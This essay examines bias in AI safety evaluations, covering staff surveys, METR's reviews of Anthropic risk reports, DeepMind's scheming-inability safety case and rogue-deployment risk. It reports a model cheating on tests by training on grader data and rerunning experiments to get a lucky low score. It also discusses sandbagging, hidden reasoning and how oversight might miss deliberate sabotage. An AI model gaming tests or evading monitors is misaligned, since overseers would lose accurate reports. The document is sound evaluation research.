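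> Here are the raw test results and the question the company has to answer. Work out your own answer before you read the company's report. Then check each step of the report against the raw results. For every objection, point to the passage and say what evidence would settle it and whether the conclusion would change if you are right. List the steps you checked and found sound. If you find no serious fault, say so.

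Nobody has tested this exact wording, but a company can test it cheaply by planting errors in a copy of an old report and counting how many the critic finds. Half the errors should make the model look safer than it is, and half should make it look more dangerous. If the critic mostly catches one kind, its reviews will bias the company's safety judgments in one direction. The same test would work on human critics.

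### Who the critic is and what happens to her objections

American intelligence agencies tried to settle the practical details in the 1970s. On 4 October 1973 an official report said that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely in the immediate future, but one began two days later. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to agreed views, and his staff spent about a year studying how to provide one. They noted that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any real effect. Colby received a compromise proposal in February 1975, but Marchio found no record that he acted on it.

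A company first has to decide who picks the critic. If the release team does, it can pick someone agreeable without noticing why. But outsiders may want a particular answer too. In 1976, under political pressure from people who thought the intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union, the new CIA director agreed to let outside "B Teams" challenge the official analysts. The director and a committee of the president's intelligence advisers chose the members. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively. The team on Soviet objectives, whose question was much broader, wrote what Marchio calls a lengthy polemic meant to discredit the analysts, and somebody leaked it. A narrow question probably helps keep a critic honest. For an AI release, someone with no stake in the release date could choose the critic and ask her to attack one claim, such as "the safeguards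 stop most attempts at misuse".

Richard Shryock, who had led the agencies' reviews of their own failures, thought the critic needed a different perspective more than greater expertise. She should not share the analysts' preconceptions or feel bound by their colleagues' consensus. She does need access to the evidence, because a critic who sees only the finished report can find gaps in its logic but can't notice a test that the team ran and left out. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed the passages it had removed from the public version to its internal stress-testing team and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The critic should eventually see everything, but probably the raw results first and the company's argument last.

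The critic's incentives, including who pays her, can bias her in either direction. She has a reason to go easy if finding a fault delays a release that her bonus depends on, and a reason to exaggerate small doubts if she gets credit for every fault. A company could give credit only for faults that someone else confirms, and give the same credit for a careful review that finds nothing.

Finally, the team should have to answer the advocate in writing. One intelligence officer asked what anyone was supposed to do after a devil's advocate had argued for another position, besides telling policymakers to worry about it. The 1975 proposal addressed this by requiring written reports from both the advocate and the officer responsible for the estimate whenever a mistake could cause very serious damage. A written answer also lets others see whether the team dealt with the objection. For example, METR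 (2026) published both its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report and an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Suppose a critic writes that the hacking test stopped every attempt after an hour, and that the model was still making progress on 12 of the 19 tasks it failed. If the team reruns those 12 tasks with a four-hour limit and the model solves 5, reporting that result answers her objection and changes the score. Saying "We are confident in our methodology" doesn't answer it. If the team decides not to rerun the tasks, it should say why, and which result would have changed its conclusion.

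## Running a capability evaluation

The hacking test in the earlier examples is imaginary, but people who run real capability evaluations face the same choices. Anthropic describes many of these choices in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. If it could, Anthropic's policy was that it would have to show in writing that it had identified the most pressing risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

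### Choices that move a score

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance. In an Anthropic test of how much a model can speed up a piece of code, Opus 4.6 made the code run 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours for a 300-fold one. The model's result was therefore just short of a day's expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one. Anthropic reported both results, but a tester could have stopped at the standard scaffold to get a reassuring answer or quoted only the experimental result to get an alarming one.

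A low score can also come from a mistake in the test, and a team that is happy with the score has little reason to look for one. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, even if they could handle a million. When it reran the tests on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, which was already in public use, the new scores didn't change its conclusions.

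Testers also have to decide which runs to exclude. Mythos Preview cheated in two new ways. In one test it moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic was right to exclude runs that failed its checks, because they would have made the model look more capable than it was.

Crashes are harder to deal with. Suppose a model succeeds in 9 of 20 runs, and tool crashes caused 4 of the failures. Its success rate is 45% if those 4 runs count and 56% if they don't. Anthropic used automated checks for faulty tools, refusals and cheating, and people then checked the top-scoring runs by hand. Hand-checking the top scores is a good way to catch cheating, but it won't find a capable model that failed because of a fault in the test.

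Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on a set of small research projects, against a threshold of 0.6 that the designer of the tests had set by judgment. Anthropic would have treated a score below 0.6 as strong evidence that the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job. A score above it meant only that the company should look more closely. This is reasonable, since someone can be good at short projects and bad at a job that lasts for months, but it also means that only a low score could have settled the question without another test. Opus 4.6 passed the thresholds on most of the company's automated research tests, and Anthropic said the tests were no longer useful for ruling out the ability and that it would probably stop using them.

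Finally, testers decide when to stop. For most of these tests, Anthropic reported the best of many runs, which is a cautious choice, but the best score tends to rise with more runs. Mythos Preview provided an extreme example when a user asked it to speed up a program. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and in its reasoning it planned eight more runs "to get a lucky low". It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes listed a stable median of about 7.58. A team makes the same mistake if it repeats a test until it gets a score it prefers.

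### Sixteen answers about a junior researcher

Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its automated tests, so it mainly used a survey of its own staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this worrying, though he thinks other developers' systems are worse.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

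Anthropic then contacted the last five. Several had given other answers that didn't seem to fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In its risk report, published later that month, Anthropic stated that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. Based on the model's limits, the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

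Anthropic later showed METR the unpublished survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with them. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

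The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL 4 is Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards), and Anthropic wrote in the opening line that it would use the survey to rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people ended up below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR rated the miscounted answer and the coarse scale as significant issues. It rated the wording, the small sample and the selective follow-up as minor, meaning very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

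METR also questioned whether Anthropic's survey asked about the right thing. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Preregistering the survey would not necessarily have led Anthropic to consider that possibility.

### How little sixteen people can rule out

Five of 16 is 31%. If the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, the share of all technical staff who would have given one of the two higher answers could plausibly have been anywhere from about 11% to 59% (the 95% confidence interval).

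Even if none of the 16 people sampled believed the model could do the job, up to about 17% of the staff might (a one-sided 95% upper bound). If 17% did, a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.83^16). If the person who never answered counts as a yes, the bound rises to about 26%.

These percentages measure what staff believe, not the chance that the model could do the job, and most of the staff could be wrong in the same direction. The 16 people weren't a random sample. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of the company's models, while this one deliberately included general researchers and people in maintenance roles. Anthropic says that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but also that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. The new group gave lower estimates of how much the model helped them than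 earlier groups did. Both the model and the kind of respondent had changed, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the difference came from each.

### Rechecking only the alarming answers

Suppose 100 people answer a similar survey. If everyone understood the question, 30 would say the model could replace a junior researcher and 70 would say it couldn't. But 8 people in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer, so the mistakes cancel and 30 still say yes. Now suppose the company interviews some of them again, and each interview corrects any misreading.

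| Whom the company interviews again | Final number of yes answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 |
| Only people who said yes | 22 |
| Only people who said no | 38 |
| Everyone | 30 |

Although every interview is fair and corrects a real mistake, interviewing only the people who said yes lowers the count by more than a quarter, because nobody finds the eight mistaken noes. A team that hoped to find danger could raise the count just as easily by interviewing only the people who said no.

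Mistakes won't usually cancel out this exactly. If a fifth of each group misread the question, 38 people would say yes at first. Interviewing only those people would leave 24, because it would remove the mistaken yeses without finding the mistaken noes. This one-sided follow-up would bring the count closer to the true figure of 30 but bias it downward.

In Anthropic's survey, the follow-up reduced the count from five to none. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. As the example shows, the count can fall without any pressure.

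Anthropic had a good reason to contact people whose answers were inconsistent, but it could have checked the other eleven for the same problem. One of them might, for example, have called a replacement unlikely while reporting that the model could finish a junior researcher's week-long tasks in a day.

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the risk report was inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic didn't have that experience to draw on when it released the model in February. Its conclusion could be right even if the procedure behind it would often fail.

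These documents don't show whether motivated reasoning affected the survey. The coarse scale, the wording, the one-sided follow-up and the miscounted answer made a reassuring result more likely, but people who simply believed the model couldn't do the job might have made the same choices.

Some of Anthropic's choices guarded against motivated reasoning. In the system card, it published the survey's first answers as well as the final ones and called the case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model". With the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report, meeting the standard for the higher threshold, for every more capable model, so that it wouldn't have to depend on a difficult judgment about ability. It published that report a few days after releasing Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic had committed to the report in advance, a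 mistaken survey answer could do less harm.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR also doubts that employees can judge very accurately how AI affects their work, partly because of its own research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 experienced programmers doing 246 tasks on their own projects, with AI use randomly allowed or disallowed for each task.

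The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The trial is good evidence that people can be wrong about AI's effect on their work even just after doing it. This is a reason to trust answers like those in Anthropic's survey less, whether they are reassuring or alarming. It doesn't suggest that the survey was too reassuring, because the programmers overrated AI, and Anthropic staff who made the same mistake would have been too quick to say that the model could replace a researcher. Judging one's own speed is also different from predicting what a model could do with better tools.

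### A trial that participants no longer wanted to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. As before, participants described each task before they learned whether they could use AI on it. Random assignment should have made the tasks with AI comparable to those without it, but participants could still choose whether to join and which tasks to submit.

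Many participants no longer wanted to work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the programmers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others refused to take part at all. METR had also made recruitment harder by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Some also found it hard to record their time, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

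| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Programmers who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides some support for this. In that reanalysis, AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% overall and by 12% on those that programmers had predicted it would shorten substantially. So the programmers seem to have had some idea which tasks AI would help with, even though the first group had been badly wrong about the overall effect.

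METR's *February 2026 progress report* concludes that recent models do speed programmers up and that this kind of trial has become unreliable. METR published the trial's problems even though the new data were unclear enough that it could have defended its well-known earlier finding for a while longer.

A preregistered plan would not have prevented most of this, because it constrains only the researchers. They can, however, use it to specify in advance what they will do if too many people drop out. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials and giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or without AI. Participants then couldn't pick tasks to suit the rules, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part.

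### The next surveys

Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, whose system card came out in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffolding. Such numbers had fallen before when Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. It suspected these would fall too, but this time it didn't have that discussion.

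Five of 18 people (28%) gave a worrying answer, about the same share as the five of 16 (31%) who initially gave one about Opus 4.6. Someone who compared only the headline results would think the number had jumped from zero to five. Changing the follow-up between surveys made the results hard to compare, though skipping it was probably fairer than contacting only one side again.

Anthropic described the new answers as consistent with the model not being a replacement. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos the system card* argues, in effect, that the company should have asked whether the answers were *inconsistent* with the model being one, and they don't seem to be. Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model at work, which it admits is hard to show to outsiders.

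Anthropic also checked several early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias. A check in the opposite direction would look for cases in which people took credit for work the model had mostly done.

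Asking more people doesn't correct a misjudgment that most of them share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a poll of 130 research staff in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Chance matters less with 130 people than with METR's 16 programmers, but if most respondents overrate AI's help, as those programmers did, the median will still be too high.

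Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic was seeing signs that its models were speeding up automated research. A careful survey matters more as the answer gets closer to the threshold.

### The survey as a preregistered plan

METR recommended more neutral wording, more respondents, and either a "<1%" option or a question that accepts any percentage. The plan below adds rules for follow-ups, missing answers and the final decision. Nobody has tested it, and its thresholds are only examples.

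| Item | Opus 4.6 survey | Plan fixed before anyone answers |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" | "Using Opus 4.6 for research" |
| Scale | Lowest option is under 50% | Any probability from 0% to 100% |
| Respondents | 16 staff from a mix of roles | 60 technical staff, drawn at random, who have each used the model for at least two days |
| Follow-up | The five people with higher answers | Everyone, with the same questions, from an interviewer who hasn't seen their answers |
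| Missing answer | Counted as a no | Reported as missing, and counted as 50% for the decision |
| Threshold | None fixed in advance | Six or more people answer 50% or higher, or the average answer is at least 10% |
| Action | Helps inform the company's decision | At the threshold, the company treats the model as able to replace a junior researcher and applies every safeguard that this requires |
| Publication | First and final counts in the system card, final count in the risk report | First and final answers together, wherever the company cites the result |

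If none of 60 randomly chosen people answered 50% or higher, the upper bound on the share of staff who would do so would be about 5% instead of 17%. The average answer matters too, because without it the model would pass even if everyone answered 40%. Counting a missing answer as 50% is deliberately cautious, and the company should say so because it pushes the result toward "dangerous".

If 60 interviews would take too long, the company could interview a random half of the people who answered below 50% and a random half of the rest. It could then use the changes it found to estimate how many answers the people it didn't interview would have changed. With only 16 respondents, it should interview everyone.

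The company should also test how well its staff make these predictions. Before the survey, it could choose ten research tasks that would each take a junior researcher about a week. Respondents would estimate the model's chance of finishing each one, and the company would then run the model on all ten. If people gave the model a 10% chance on tasks that it finished half the time, their low answers to the main question would deserve less trust. The company should choose the tasks itself, since METR's programmers held back the ones they didn't want to do without AI. It should ask separately how much the model speeds up research without replacing anyone.

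Last, the plan should name the test that comes next if the model does too well on the current one. Otherwise the company has to choose a replacement after learning that the result of the old test was unwelcome. Anthropic has since moved some way toward this with CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of technical problems that the company has already solved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports a score of 62.8% and says the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so 85% is harder to reach than it sounds. The figure is public, so if a later model reaches it, outsiders can see whether the company accepts the result or finds a reason to discount the test.

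## Writing and reviewing a safety case

Before releasing a model, a company has to argue that the release is safe enough, given the model's capability evaluation score, its safeguards and how people will use it. The company makes this argument in a safety case, and its engineers usually know what the document should conclude before they start writing.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). A document that concludes a system is dangerous doesn't count as a safety case.

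### Looking for reasons to say yes

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues that having to show a system is safe biases engineers' search for evidence. They look for signs of safety and interpret doubtful evidence as favorable. If they had to show how the system could kill someone, they would look in other places. She therefore recommends that they start by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

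A team that wants to release a model with some hacking skill could collect the model's low test scores, describe the filters that block harmful requests, and point to months of trouble-free use inside the company. Even if all of this is true, the team may never have tried to work out how a criminal would get past the filters, because the safety case looks complete without that analysis.

The best-known warning comes from the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the work a box-ticking exercise in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Most people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it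 had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards on its list open and about 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

A belief that the aircraft was safe could explain this as well as motivated reasoning could, although a contractor with a job to finish also had a reason to want a reassuring answer. One crash also cannot show how often safety cases fail, because the accidents that good safety cases prevent never lead to an inquiry.

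Defenders of safety cases reply that an explicit argument is easier to attack. If a company writes down each step, critics can look for the faulty one, which they can't do if it says only that it tested its model thoroughly. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them shorter and suggested calling them "risk cases". Anthropic already calls its documents risk reports and still argues in them that the risk is very low, so a new name may not change much. The defenders are right that explicit arguments are easier to attack, but this helps only if someone has enough time and access to attack them.

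### Writing the doubts into the case

In 2021 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the writers do some of the attacking themselves. They aim for a case in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. For a claim about hacking, the steps might go like this:

1. The team states the claim precisely. "The model is not a hacking risk" is too vague to attack. A better version would be "For the next six months, an untrained customer can't use this model, with any public tool, to take over an office network of 50 computers."
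2. The team lists the defeaters for each step of its argument. The practice network may have been harder to break into than a real one. The model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A customer may have better tools than the testers did.
3. The team resolves each defeater that it can. It might rerun the tests with the best public tools, for example. If the model then succeeds, the team has to narrow the claim or give it up.
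4. The team records whatever it couldn't resolve as residual doubt. It estimates how likely and how serious the problem is, explains why the risk is tolerable and names the person who accepted it.
5. Somebody builds a counter-case, which is a full argument for the opposite claim with its own evidence. Here it would argue that an untrained customer *could* take over the network.

Writing a counter-case can help a team notice a problem that is easy to miss in a list of defeaters. For example, the team may decide that each of ten doubts is small enough to accept, and miss that three of them together make a break-in plausible.

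Motivated reasoning can still affect every step, and the fourth is probably the easiest to abuse. A team that wants a release can accept an awkward doubt as residual when a week of testing would have resolved it. It would help if someone outside the team decided which doubts it may accept. People who want to stop a release can treat every open doubt as proof of danger, so their argument needs the same steps. If they claim that the model would let an amateur shut down a hospital, one defeater is that free software may already let him do it.

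Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether Assurance 2.0 makes safety judgments more accurate. The experiments on assigned critics are the closest evidence, but their participants had little at stake.

### Six outsiders and a case about scheming

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case published in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how six people reviewed that argument using Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

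Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The group then worked out ways the model could cause harm, searched the argument for defeaters and built three counter-cases. The first was that DeepMind's tests couldn't show that the model lacked the dangerous abilities, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging. The second was that people would struggle to oversee a system that works faster than they do and produces more than they can read. The third was that testing a product isn't enough unless somebody also checks how the company builds and manages it, as regulators do for aircraft and medical devices.

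The reviewers thought DeepMind had been unusually open about its argument and some of its doubts. This supports the defenders of safety cases, because the reviewers could find weak steps only where DeepMind had written the steps down. But they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it purely as research, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed some defeaters and still expected its case to hold for the near future, but it didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it accepted that risk.

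DeepMind's argument has two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, such as knowing that it is an AI and how its developers monitor it. The second is that Gemini did too badly on tests of these abilities to have both. If the first premise is true, a model that lacks either ability can't cause severe harm by scheming. But if severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, the stealth tests no longer matter, and the case depends entirely on situational awareness.

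### A claim about stealth and two software failures

DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those people to succeed. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in DeepMind's paper, and considered the comparison an intuitive analogy.

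They then looked for cases where severe harm had happened under ordinary oversight without any stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change that nobody had hidden. A model with permission to make such changes might therefore need far less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

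The two examples are weaker than they look. DeepMind's paper hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. CrowdStrike's update meets the reviewers' definition, but DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and the CrowdStrike failure probably didn't do that. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to get a deliberately harmful change approved and might give itself away in the process.

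They still weaken DeepMind's claim, because it relied on the oversight of people being good enough. If reviewers can miss a disastrous mistake when nobody is trying to deceive them, they could also miss a deliberate one that looks like an ordinary mistake. DeepMind could repair the claim by defining the harm, listing the systems that Gemini can change, and testing how often people catch a bad change to one of them. The claim might hold if severe harm is defined strictly enough.

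Barrett and colleagues also asked how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

Suppose a model that lacks the ability for stealth fails a stealth test 95% of the time, and a model that has it still fails 60% of the time, because the prompt was poor or the model held back. A failure is then about 1.6 times as likely from a model that lacks the ability (0.95 ÷ 0.60). Someone who was 50% sure that the model lacked it should be about 61% sure after one failure and about 91% sure after five independent failures. But if the same poor prompt affected all five tests, so that the model would fail either all of them or none, they should still be only about 61%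 sure after five. The reviewers thought DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. They gave no figures of their own because these would have been very subjective.

### A review that sets out to find danger

The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They call this a powerful way to counter the confirmation bias of a safety case's writers. It also gives the reviewers a conclusion to argue for, which is the problem Leveson saw in safety cases.

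The reviewers may have used Knight Capital as a counterexample because it suited their argument, even though it fell below their own threshold. They also judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although it may have been only a research paper. Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the reviewers' paper, which concludes that the review demonstrated the value of such methods. None of this shows the criticisms are wrong. Barrett and colleagues didn't claim to have shown Gemini was dangerous, and they said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

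Opposing biases don't necessarily cancel out. If DeepMind overlooks the weak steps in its argument and the reviewers overlook the strong ones, a manager who reads both documents still doesn't know how likely the harm is. The arrangement works better when each side has to answer the other. For example, DeepMind could have pointed out the problem with Knight Capital, and the reviewers could have replied with a better case. There was time for only one round, but Barrett and colleagues say other reviews might allow several.

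Reviewers can also limit the bias themselves. They could check each counterexample against their own definitions and list the steps they tried and failed to refute. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers estimate the remaining risk and identify the weakest parts of a case before reading the developer's opinion on either. This would stop the developer's view from influencing theirs, but it wouldn't correct any bias the reviewers already had.

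### What METR's questions changed

METR had much better access when it reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports on sabotage. The 2025 report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the 2026 report covered Opus 4.6. In both, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own, for example by poisoning a later model's training data. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team reviewed both reports, and METR read drafts of those reviews and the passages Anthropic had removed from the public versions.

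For the first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, one of which concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning without giving them up. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic looked again when METR asked for details, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

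This shows what an outsider can add. The person who first answered may have been honest, and nobody had a reason to check a reassuring answer until METR asked. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It interviewed only one before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), has two versions because Anthropic revised its report between 11 February and 3 March. In the draft, Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, focusing on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR "mostly" agreed with this claim but objected that other kinds of training could also produce such goals. After the revision, METR dropped the objection and agreed.

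| | 2025 report (Opus 4 and 4.1) | 2026 report (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 6 in an earlier version of the review, 3 in the final one | 2 removed after the revision, 6 left |
| Minor issues | 17 in an earlier version, 9 in the final one | 6 removed after the revision, 9 left |
| Critical issues | None | None |
| What Anthropic revised | Sections affected by training pressure on the model's reasoning | Among others, the argument about where dangerous goals could come from |
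| Key claim METR still doubted | Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks ("mostly agree") | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests ("uncertain") |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed, before and after the revision, that the risk was very low but not negligible |

The drop in the number of issues is only a rough measure of improvement, because some issues in the final 2025 review weren't in the earlier version. In 2026, METR also dropped or downgraded some objections because of information Anthropic gave it privately, so readers can't fully check those decisions.

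One of the errors made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that those experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. This was sensible, because a mistake in either direction is evidence about how carefully a company checks its results.

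### What agreement can show

METR found many faults in both reports but agreed with both conclusions. We would expect this if the conclusions were sound and Anthropic had argued for them imperfectly. Both reports relied partly on the models' limited abilities, which METR had measured itself. But we would expect the same result if the review was too weak to detect a wrong conclusion.

The lack of critical issues doesn't help decide between these explanations. METR calls an issue critical only if it is likely to change the key conclusion or make METR disagree with it. So "we found no critical issues" and "we agree with the conclusion" are largely the same finding, and readers shouldn't count them as two reassuring results.

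METR's dependence on Anthropic for much of its information may have weakened its check. In the 2025 review, METR couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into training. It also received the internal team's draft review soon after starting, which may have influenced where it looked. For the Nimrod, the Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise check BAE's work. METR did far more, but a one-line statement that an independent reviewer agreed would look the same in both cases.

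However, METR does not appear to approve every argument it reviews. It called the one that relied on the staff survey inadequate, and wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information about that argument and might have rated some of the issues critical.

Part of the outside evidence was the model's record in public use. METR said it would have been less confident about sabotage if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in use for weeks without a major incident. Many users would probably have noticed a dramatic new ability during those weeks, but we can learn little about rare events from such a short record. If the model had been out for four weeks without a major incident, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three incidents every four weeks. Even if it caused one major incident a year on average, there would be about a 93% chance of seeing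 none in four weeks. A long record can also give false reassurance, as 30 years of successful flying did for the people who assessed the Nimrod.

Reviewers could make their agreement more informative by writing down, before they see the evidence, what would make them disagree. In 2025 METR similarly recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence would have changed its conclusion if that evidence had turned out differently. METR also suggested that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. Both recommendations apply the idea behind preregistration to a safety case.

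### When outsiders choose the question

By the time a safety case is reviewed, the developer has already decided what to argue. In early 2026, METR instead wrote its own assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of private information about how they used and monitored the models.

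METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

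This is compatible with "very low but not negligible", though it sounds more alarming. Anthropic had asked about the risk of catastrophe, and a small rogue deployment that staff quickly shut down wouldn't be one. The choice of question still affects which finding readers see first. Developers who want to reassure people will probably ask about catastrophe, and evaluators who want to warn them have a reason to ask about early signs.

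METR had more independence than in its earlier reviews, because the companies had no right to approve the report. But they could have any private information removed, and until they approved the use of that information, they could leave the project without anyone announcing it, so readers can't know whether another company took part and left. METR also admits that it omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Each omission is reasonable on its own, but together they will make companies look better if METR didn't apply the same test to flattering claims.

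External review has continued since then, but developers still have a lot of discretion over it. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would show the removed passages to some external reviewers and ask whether the removals were justified. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 risk report, and thinks it should at least do so for the next report.

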